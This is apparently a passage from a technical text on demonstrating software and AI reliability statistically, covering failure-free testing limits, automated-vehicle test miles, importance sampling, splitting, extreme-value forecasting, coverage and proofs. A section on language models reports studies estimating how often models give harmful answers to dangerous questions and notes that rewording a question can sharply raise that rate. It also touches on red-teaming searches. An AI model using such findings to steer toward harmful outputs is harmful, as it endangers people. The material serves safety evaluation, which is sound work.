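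Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical request. A client wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 10⁸ hours without failure. This exceeds the 4.6 × 10⁷ hours required at 99 percent confidence in their table, but the annex requires ten times as much as the table. They argue that the logs are insufficient whichever figure is used, because the client cannot show that the new use has the same distribution of inputs. They also say that exactly the same inputs would have to occur again, which is stricter than the mathematics requires. The two sets of inputs only have to come from the same distribution, but that is very hard to establish for a general-purpose operating system.

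Daniels and Tudor reject the approach much more broadly. They argue that the formulas treat every execution as having the same chance of success, and that this is unwarranted for most software. In one of their examples, a program would pass 46,000 tests in a row but give a wrong output on the 65,536th execution, when its 16-bit counter wraps round to zero. In another, a program that mishandles 29 February runs without failure for 35,040 hours, from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

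Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that Daniels and Tudor had not defined what counts as a trial. If the software returns to a known state before each trial, the counter cannot carry over between trials. That answer is sound only if the system resets as often in use as it did in testing. If every test starts from zero but the installed system runs for months, the tests will never reach the overflow.

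The leap-year example is a weaker objection than it seems when only one copy of the program is running. A clean record of 35,040 hours supports a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That claim would have been true, because one failure every four years is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The record did not justify believing that the program was correct, but the formula does not imply that it did. The objection is much stronger when many copies are running. A thousand copies running side by side would accumulate 35 million hours and appear to support a limit of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, and then all of them would fail on the same day. Daniels and Tudor make the related point that running a million copies for an hour each gives little evidence of how the software behaves in its second hour.

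*A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) separates misuse of a method from the question of whether its model fits the system. Littlewood and Strigini consider it a textbook mistake to test a program without sampling the dates on which it will run. They consider the model reasonable for reactor protection, since demands may be a year apart and one is unlikely to affect the next. They cite the primary protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England, which needed only a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³ because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired backup. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated that level with high confidence.

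Daniels and Tudor cited aviation's record instead. They knew of no passenger flight on which software built to the avionics standard DO-178B, or its successor DO-178C, had destroyed the aircraft by departing from its requirements, after nearly 30 years of the standards' use and with about 27,000 commercial jets in service. Littlewood and Strigini found the record extraordinarily impressive, but replied that citing it was itself a loosely stated statistical argument. If each jet flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet accumulates about 81 million hours annually, and it would need 37 years without such a loss to support a limit of 10⁻⁹ losses per hour at 95 percent confidence. The record also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

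The annex is easy to misread, even for its critics. Nearly 500,000 hours of operation without failure give 99 percent confidence that the software's failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* instead states that they can give 99 percent confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without failure. A system with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour has only a 37 percent chance of lasting that long.

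The two sides agree that nobody should simply look up a number in the table. The standard's third edition is meant to help. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is the draft of Part 7 that went to national committees for a vote. IEC lists new wording, explanations and examples in Annex D among the changes for the new edition. More guidance will not satisfy everyone. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list discussion of an earlier draft, Jones (2022) objected that engineers know practically nothing about the reliability of software.

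### Using failures as evidence

Software usually fails during testing, and its developers fix it and continue testing. Reliability growth models use this failure history, which the failure-free formula ignores. They fit a trend to the running times between successive failures and estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix. The estimate depends on the trend continuing, which may not happen if a new team takes over the debugging or the developers add functions.

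There are many such models, and no one can tell in advance which will suit a particular program. Littlewood and Strigini propose judging the models by their past predictions on the same program. After each failure, an analyst fits the model to the data so far, predicts the time to the next failure, and then compares the prediction with the actual time. If a model has predicted the median time to the next failure 90 times, about 45 of the actual times should be shorter than predicted. If 70 are shorter, the model is too optimistic and the analyst should correct or discard it.

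Even an accurate model does not make a program reliable quickly. Littlewood gives data from the debugging of a command and control system, with times in seconds of execution:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

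Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. After nearly 21 hours of execution and 130 failures, the program still ran for only about 18 minutes on average before failing.

Littlewood found the same pattern of diminishing returns in every data set his research centre had analysed. Developers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In data on large IBM systems that Adams published in 1984, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of execution. Fixing one of those would barely change the failure rate, although a thousand of them together would still cause a failure every five years.

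Littlewood thought the last fix was an even more serious problem for safety-critical software. Most growth models assume that repairs succeed, or average out the occasional bad one. But a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and earlier failure times contain no information about it. His cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last fix. The assessor then uses the formula for clean tests again.

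### Butler and Finelli's limit

At some point the required testing becomes impossible. A requirement that strict is for ultra-high reliability, and the limits for airliner flight control are the usual example. Two NASA researchers worked out what testing them would involve. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. This is equivalent to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the familiar aviation figure. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

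−10 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

One copy would therefore run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing many copies at once divides the time by the number of copies, but 10,000 copies would still need a million hours, or 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

A single failure also provides very little evidence. To show at 99 percent confidence that the system meets the requirement, a tester would need 4.6 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, or about 525 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

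Butler and Finelli then tested whether a growth model could shorten the testing. They took data from an earlier experiment on a program whose probability of failure per input was 0.98 after one bug was removed and 0.00077 after six were removed. On the fitted trend, removing each further bug would cut the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. A flight control system that processes ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in ten hours, so the requirement becomes a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

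Under the model, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. The last of these would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, and waiting for it to appear would take 340,000 years at normal speed, roughly 30 percent as long as the single-copy life test. The shortest wait for the last bug among the six programs in the experiment was 45,000 years. A line through six points can't be trusted that far beyond the data, but Butler and Finelli's argument does not depend on its accuracy, because they assumed that the model held perfectly and still found the test impossible.

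They conceded that the result is different for systems that rarely have to act and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure in testing falls from more than a million years to 16 days. They regarded this as a special case. A flight control system cannot slow down its inputs, slower systems usually need longer to process each input, and checking the answers also takes time. Simulation methods that concentrate on dangerous cases can also reduce the number of tests, but they require further assumptions.

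### Miles for automated vehicles

The same formula gives a test distance for cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, matching that rate at 95 percent confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. This is the 3/λ rule:

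3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Paddock said in a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, a tester would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no deaths in 10 million miles. After seeing no deaths over that distance, the tester could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the cars' death rate was below about 27 times the human rate.

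Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles. The upper figures make more sense if the goal is to measure the rate rather than set a limit on it. The relative error of a count of k events is roughly 1.96/√k at 95 percent confidence, so measuring a death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Measuring it to within 5 percent would take about 140 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the vehicles went on sale.

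Claims about more frequent outcomes, such as injuries, need fewer test miles. Fortune reports 2.29 million injuries and 32,028 deaths over about 3 trillion miles of US driving in 2013. By the same rule, showing that automated vehicles cause injuries at no more than the human rate would take roughly 4 million miles without an injury. But a low injury rate implies a low death rate only if automated vehicles have about the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as human drivers, which may not be true. All these figures also assume that the software and the roads stay the same during testing, and that is hard to ensure when the developer keeps improving the system.

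### When the numbers are within reach

Butler and Finelli's conclusion applies to very strict requirements on software that runs continuously. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can do much better with some other software. Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, built an automated test environment for a control algorithm already in service. The environment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, and most of the running time went on the test oracle, an executable version of the specification. Claiming a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻⁶ at 99 percent confidence requires 4.6 million tests without a failure. At Ashmore's speed, a 32-core computer would finish them in about seven and a half minutes.

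Some programs have so few possible inputs that engineers can test them all. Ashmore's example takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which gives 2²⁷ combinations, or about 134 million. The same computer could test them all in under four hours. If the output depends only on those inputs and the oracle is right, the tester has no sampling error to report and doesn't need an operational profile.

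Ashmore also argued, against engineers who doubt that a rough number is worth having, that an estimate within a factor of ten is enough to show where effort should go. Suppose a system fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if a software component A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with a probability of 10⁻² and C with a probability of 10⁻⁵. Engineers commonly give the software an implausibly low failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C appear to be the only part worth improving. But if they can justify only 10⁻² for A, and A and B fail independently, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴, ten times the probability that C fails.

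Ashmore did not claim that the method suits every program. Someone still has to build the oracle and find out how the software will be used, although he thought testers could run several plausible profiles without needing an impractical number of tests. For software that runs in real time, 4.6 million tests would take 4.6 million hours, which he described as stretching the bounds of plausibility. His proposal therefore does not solve the flight control problem that Butler and Finelli raised.

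Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They also disagreed with people who used the impossibility of demonstrating 10⁻⁹ to defend certification without numbers. They argued that if the calculation shows little ground for confidence before a system enters service, regulators and the public should know. Society could then openly accept a less strict requirement, at least for the system's early years, or decide not to use the system.

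They accepted that faster and cheaper computers had made very large test campaigns feasible, but warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. The proposed protection system for a new British reactor, for instance, had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁹. If its software were as quick to test as Ashmore's algorithm, 32 cores could run the necessary 4.6 billion tests in about five days. But if those tests left out a kind of demand that makes up one in a million, the true pfd could still be a thousand times worse than the limit.

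## Estimating rare failures by simulation and extrapolation

When a failure is too rare to appear in any feasible number of ordinary tests, engineers can estimate its probability in three ways. They can test dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice and correct the estimate afterwards, split the failure into stages that are each fairly common, or measure how close the system came to failing and extrapolate. All three reduce the testing needed but add assumptions that an assessor has to check.

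### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling draws test cases from a distribution in which failures are more common. As in the pfd formula, p(x) is the probability of demand x in use, and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let q(x) be the probability that the tester selects x. The estimate from n tests is

pfd ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is called the weight. If a demand is a thousand times more common in the tests than in use, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average the estimate equals the true pfd, provided that every demand on which the system can fail has some chance of being tested.

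Suppose one demand in 10,000 involves a child running out from behind a parked van, and a braking function fails on a tenth of those demands and on no others. Its pfd is then 10⁻⁵. A tester runs 2,000 simulated demands and makes half of them run-outs, so each run-out has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The function fails on about 100 of the 1,000 run-outs, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, or 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 10 percent. Ordinary random testing would need about ten million demands for the same precision.

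The figure of one in 10,000 must come from road data, and the estimate can be no more accurate than that figure. If children really run out on one demand in 1,000, the pfd is 10⁻⁴ and the estimate is ten times too low. More simulations won't reveal the mistake. The calculated standard error is still 10 percent, because every failure has the same wrong weight.

Failures on demands that the tester considers safe can distort the estimate just as much. The other 1,000 demands each have a weight of about 2. Suppose the system also fails on one in 100,000 demands of this kind, which doubles the true pfd. The tester has a 99 percent chance of seeing no such failure and reporting half the true figure. Otherwise, a single failure adds 2/2,000, or 0.001, and the estimate is about 50 times too high. The method is still right on average over many runs, but a single run gives a misleading estimate.

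### Rare answers from language models

For a language model, engineers with access to its internals can calculate some of the weights exactly. The model produces text in tokens (words or parts of words), and software usually picks each token at random according to probabilities the model calculates. The same question can therefore get thousands of refusals and one harmful answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions when the software always picked the most probable token. When the software sampled tokens at random instead, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the questions.

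To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They also mixed in the original model's probabilities, so that any answer the original could give remained possible. Most estimates from 1,000 samples per question agreed with brute-force counts from 10,000. They reported needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

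This check is weakest for the rarest answers. If a harmful answer has a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 samples have a 37 percent chance of containing none, and the comparison left out questions whose samples contained no harmful answers. Some of the estimates were as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², too low to confirm with any feasible number of samples. The test oracle was another language model, which can also make mistakes.

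Rewording a question could greatly change the estimate. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19 with the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. The failure rate in use therefore depends on how often people choose each wording, which exact weights for the answers do not measure.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the opposite case, where the input is random and the model always picks its top-scoring token. They tried to estimate how often a particular token would score highest in three very small models. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and established the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

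Two of their methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that produced the token. The other two extrapolated from ordinary inputs. One fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The other split each set of activations into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined them to make about 4.3 billion artificial cases. The results below are typical error factors, converted from mean squared logarithmic errors.

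| Method | Typical error, 1-layer model | Typical error, 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13-fold | 14-fold |
| Bell curve fitted to scores | 11-fold | 12-fold |
| Recombined activations | 7-fold | 9-fold |
| Importance sampling, input tokens chosen independently | 4-fold | 7-fold |
| Importance sampling, input tokens chosen jointly | 6-fold | 5-fold |

Importance sampling did best, but the reported errors are optimistic for every method. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, and nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

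### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Importance sampling needs a test distribution that already produces failures. Splitting works towards them gradually. The tester chooses a score that rises as the system gets closer to failure, and a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on, up to failure itself at L_K. Then

P(failure) = P(reach L₁) · P(reach L₂, given L₁) · … · P(reach L_K, given L_K₋₁)

For a car, the score could be how close it comes to a pedestrian. The tester runs 1,000 simulations and keeps the 100 closest passes. The tester then makes small random changes to copies of these to produce 1,000 new simulations, all at least as close as the farthest of the 100. Within that limit, the new simulations follow the same distribution as situations in use. The tester keeps the closest 100 again and repeats the process. If 100 of the 1,000 simulations in the sixth round end in collisions, the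 estimated probability of a collision is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. If all the runs were independent, the standard error after these 6,000 simulations would be about 23 percent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million simulations to reach the same precision.

In practice the copies resemble one another, so the real error is larger. Biases also multiply across stages, so overestimating the probability at each of the six stages by 20 percent would triple the result. Selecting runs by their score must also lead towards the failure in question. If the car hits pedestrians only when its camera restarts, the closest passes in the early rounds may include no restarts.

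Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem. Because text is hard to change gradually, they varied the model's activations instead. Their score was the target token's margin over the most likely other token. This margin is negative until the target is the most likely token. They also replaced Wu and Hilton's error measure, which is undefined for an estimate of zero, with one that needs no correction based on the true answers.

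Without that correction, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the 2-layer model. Recombined activations tended to overestimate, so they beat splitting when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. An assessor therefore needs to decide which kind of error matters more before choosing a method.

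Parulekar and Liu do not offer their estimates as certification. Their sampler relies on a fitted distribution of activations and can sample activations that no actual text would produce. The true values are also uncertain for the smallest probabilities. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of about 48 percent.

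### Extrapolating from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none occurred. They measured the probability p that each test query would produce a harmful output and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

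Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. With a straight-line extrapolation, every tenfold increase in queries brings the exponent a third closer to zero, so the forecast is about 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 0.017 for the worst of 100,000. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, about a third as large, the forecast for 100,000 would have been 0.003, nearly six times lower.

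In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability that a query would produce one particular harmful sentence, because calculating this takes little computation.

The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test queries, was wrong by a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of their forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger samples were more accurate, with 86 percent of those from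 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

Another, smaller experiment counted actual answers containing a key word from the instructions. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, partly because a few hundred samples per query are too few to measure very small probabilities. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

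None of these tests covered a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the sample, and all assumed that users would send the same kinds of query as the testers. Angell and colleagues later made a similar forecast with direct estimates of harm. They used 30 percent of 7,725 paraphrased questions to predict the worst risk in the other 70 percent, and the predictions matched it well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every question had versions in both groups, which makes the result weak evidence about questions on new subjects.

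### What scenario tests leave out

Developers of automated vehicles often test them in selected difficult situations, such as a car cutting in on a wet road, instead of accumulating ordinary miles. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that this practice lacks a sound rule for when to stop, an estimate of the remaining risk, and a rigorous way to turn a simulator's accuracy into a statement about safety. Developers often stop when they have covered a set share of scenario types, but that share depends on arbitrary choices, such as how they divide speeds into bands.

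They propose estimating the probability of failure per scenario, θ, by dividing driving into n types:

θ = θ₁ · Op₁ + θ₂ · Op₂ + … + θₙ · Opₙ

Here θᵢ is the probability of failure within type i, and Opᵢ is the share of real driving scenarios that belong to that type. Scenario tests can supply θᵢ but not Opᵢ. With both, a developer could stop testing once the estimated risk, including its uncertainty, was low enough.

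Zhao and colleagues also dispute the assumption that difficult scenarios are always better for finding faults. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 types of scenario, and a fault causes failure in 1 percent of the scenarios of one type. The developer has about a 63 percent chance of finding the fault. If that type makes up one in 10,000 real driving scenarios, 10,000 tests drawn at random from real driving would have only about a 1 percent chance of finding it. If the type makes up a tenth of real driving, random testing would almost certainly find the fault, and the fault would be a thousand times more likely to cause a failure on the road than in the rarer case.

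### Measuring the gap between simulator and road

A simulator can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate. One common method replays recorded traffic around the tested car. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) points out that the recorded vehicles cannot react. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the car behind follows its recorded path and may hit it.

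Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing failure rates directly. The simulator passes if its estimate is within a chosen distance ε of the road estimate, at a chosen confidence level. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulations (2.25 percent). They set ε at 2 percentage points and require 95 percent confidence.

The difference is 1.15 points. Its standard error is

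√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088

or 0.88 points. This gives only 83 percent confidence that the gap is below 2 points, so the simulator fails. Doubling the simulations, with 102 near misses in 4,000, raises the figure to 91 percent. The developers then improve the simulator and get 58 near misses in 2,000, which just passes. They go on to run 50,000 simulations and obtain a near-miss rate of 2.83 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2.7 to 3.0 percent.

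That narrow interval applies to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a rate from about 1.8 to 5.0 percent, and more simulation cannot narrow that range without independent evidence that the simulator is accurate. Adjusting the simulator until it matches the same 500 scenarios also risks copying their peculiarities. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small road sample can make the comparison misleading, and they also want evidence about the simulator's physical models and development.

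The comparison is least useful for crashes. If a car crashes in one scenario in a million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly include none, and a simulator that can't produce crashes will appear to match perfectly. Near misses are common enough to compare, but the developer has to show how they relate to crashes. The rates can also be equal when the failures are different, for example if near misses happen at junctions in real driving and during lane changes in the simulator.

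### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Developers also search for failures directly through red-teaming, in which people or programs look for inputs that make a model misbehave. One success proves that the failure is possible and gives developers something to fix. It does not show how often the failure will happen in use, because the search favors inputs likely to cause failures. Wu and Hilton point out that a search can become importance sampling if the tester can calculate the weights, which depend on how likely the search was to pick each input and how likely that input is in use.

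Jones and colleagues write that a search can mislead testers by finding a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it, or by looking in the wrong place and missing a common one. A search that finds no failure therefore puts no upper limit on the failure probability unless the testers know how likely it was to find one.

Engineers can sometimes estimate an output's probability even when finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into one of 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Treating the scrambling as random gives a good estimate of the probability of any particular output, 2⁻²⁵⁶. The estimate depends on understanding how the function works, and engineers rarely understand a trained network that well.

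Records of real AI failures have a similar limitation. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) note in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that these records seldom include the amount of use, such as hours of work or the number of calls to other software. They use such reports to classify the causes of failure and do not calculate rates.

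## What coverage, proof and development process can show

Most of the evidence in a typical assurance case does not estimate a failure rate. Developers report how much of the code their tests ran, which standard they followed and what they have proved about the design. These practices can make failures less likely, but an assessor who wants to rely on them needs to know by how much.

### Code coverage

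Coverage is the share of a program's parts that a test suite exercises. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran. Branch coverage, which some authors call decision coverage, counts decision outcomes, so full coverage requires each decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the suite to show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. DO-178B requires full MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software.

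Suppose a car brakes, much as SMIRK does, when three conditions hold: its detector reports a pedestrian, the image resembles the training data and the scene is physically plausible. One test that meets all three conditions runs the braking statement. Adding a test that fails one condition covers both branches. MC/DC takes four tests: one that meets every condition and three that each fail a different one. Testing every combination would take eight tests, and that number doubles with each further condition.

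Full coverage does not reveal a wrong requirement. Tests with full MC/DC could have confirmed that the A320 at Warsaw blocked reverse thrust whenever its wheels were not turning, but that requirement was itself the problem. Code coverage also means little for a neural network. The program that runs the network executes nearly the same instructions for every image, so a single photograph can achieve full statement coverage.

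Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether coverage predicts how well a test suite finds faults. They drew 31,000 random suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs and ran them on mutants, copies of a program that each contain a small artificial fault such as a negated condition. When they ignored suite size, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of mutants detected was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that a suite with higher coverage always detected more. But larger suites have higher coverage and also detect more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. It fell from about 0.85 to almost zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

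The choice of coverage measure made little difference, and Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that the MC/DC requirement might raise costs without improving quality. Their data only weakly support this. The strictest measure they used was a relative of MC/DC that requires every combination of conditions, and even the developers' complete suites achieved only 9 to 70 percent coverage on it. None of the suites resembled those that DO-178B requires, which must achieve full coverage, and some earlier studies had found that coverage began to matter only at very high levels.

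Six years later, Holmes co-wrote a critique of the method with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) argued that researchers should not hold suite size fixed. Coverage and size rise together, so holding size fixed leaves little variation in coverage to correlate with fault detection. Developers also write tests to exercise new behaviour rather than to reach a chosen number, and the size of the suite follows from that.

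Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem in similar studies of real faults, where the only outcome for each suite is whether it found the fault. If 90 percent of suites find it, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.58, however closely coverage and detection are related. This limit does not explain the low figures for Joda Time, because the share of mutants detected is not a yes-or-no outcome.

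Chen and colleagues ran an experiment on 231 real faults. They picked existing tests at random, kept only those that increased coverage, and compared the resulting suites with random suites of the same size. On average, the suites chosen for coverage were more likely to find the fault. Once coverage was complete, choosing further tests that detected new mutants worked better than starting again with coverage as the goal. However, when they removed tests from a suite that had found the fault, keeping its coverage the same, the smaller suite often missed the fault.

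Coverage is therefore a reasonable goal when choosing tests, but a poor measure of how many faults remain. It is an even worse measure of the failure rate, because a test suite could find many faults as rare as those in the IBM data and barely change the pfd. Jackson described MC/DC as extremely costly and wrote that studies had yet to substantiate its benefits. An assessor can learn more from low coverage, which identifies code that nobody has tested, than from high coverage.

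### Neuron coverage

Researchers adapted the idea for neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. They hoped that inputs activating unused neurons would expose untested behaviour.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues modified methods that search for misclassified images so that they also favoured images activating more neurons. Increasing neuron coverage produced test suites that found fewer defects, favoured particular output classes and contained images that were less natural. Yang and colleagues replicated another study critical of coverage in 2022 and confirmed that generating tests to increase coverage uncovered fewer defects than searching directly for errors.

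A plausible reason for these results is that a neuron has no assigned meaning, whereas a branch in a program usually corresponds to a case that a programmer thought about. A network's behaviour also depends on combinations of many neurons, so ordinary daylight images could activate every neuron in a sign detector without showing how the detector responds to low sun.

### What a good track record supports

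Developers often argue that a product is reliable because their methods have worked before. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how far such a record can take the argument. They assumed that projects are independent and that each succeeds with the same unknown probability p, where success means that the product meets its reliability requirement. An assessor who at first considers every value of p equally likely will, after n successes in n projects, give p the probability density (n + 1)pⁿ. The probability that the next project succeeds is then

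∫ p · (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

with the integral taken from 0 to 1. Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes 98 successes without a failure.

The remaining 8 percent can dominate the risk. Suppose a successful project delivers a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and an unsuccessful one 10⁻². After ten successes, the chance that the next product fails on a random demand is

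(11/12) · 10⁻⁴ + (1/12) · 10⁻² ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻⁴

which is about nine times the target.

An assessor may already know something about an established method before seeing new evidence. Someone who is already 99 percent sure, as if they had seen 98 successes, would be only 99.1 percent sure after ten more. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the initial belief, and Littlewood and Strigini did not think the evidence for most development methods justified such a strong one.

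They considered their assumptions optimistic because projects differ. For example, they found no convincing way to measure how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a flight control system. The count of successes is also doubtful when the requirement is very strict, because developers cannot properly count a product as a success if testing cannot show that it meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. Process evidence can still support a modest initial belief, which test results then update.

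### Do safety standards work?

A standard is a development method shared by many companies, so in principle its track record could be much longer than one company's. But few people have tried to measure the effect of standards, and an expensive standard is not always the most effective option. Jackson gives the example of Microsoft, which spent heavily on Common Criteria security certification although its internal measures were known to be cheaper and more effective.

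In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015), a NASA report on a workshop about how to assess standards, Graydon and Holloway argued that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data.

An experiment to measure a standard's effect on accidents would have to be enormous. Suppose the standard halves the rate at which software causes aircraft losses, from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need to observe about 68 losses over about 4.5 billion flight hours, half of them flown under the standard and half without it. The world's commercial jets, at 81 million hours a year, would take about 56 years to fly that many hours.

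Researchers could run a much smaller trial if they measured a more common outcome. For example, they could plant faults in a design and count how many reviewers find under each standard. They would then have to show that finding more planted faults leads to fewer failures in use.

### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every input within its assumptions, which no sample of tests can do. Engineers might prove that a design never locks up, or that it produces an output only if two modules agree. They can also prove that the code matches its formal specification.

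Littlewood and Strigini saw two ways a proof could mislead. First, it may contain a mistake, made by a person or by the software that produced the proof. An assessor could in principle assign a probability to such a mistake but would have trouble using it, because a program with a faulty proof might have a very high or a very low failure rate. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem. Their deeper concern was that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Bridge designers allow for such mismatches by adding strength, but software has no clear equivalent because it often has no measurable stress to withstand.

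The assumptions also need checking. Jackson gives the example of an analysis of a C program that is valid only if the program never reads outside an array's bounds. The analysis should not be trusted unless someone can establish that.

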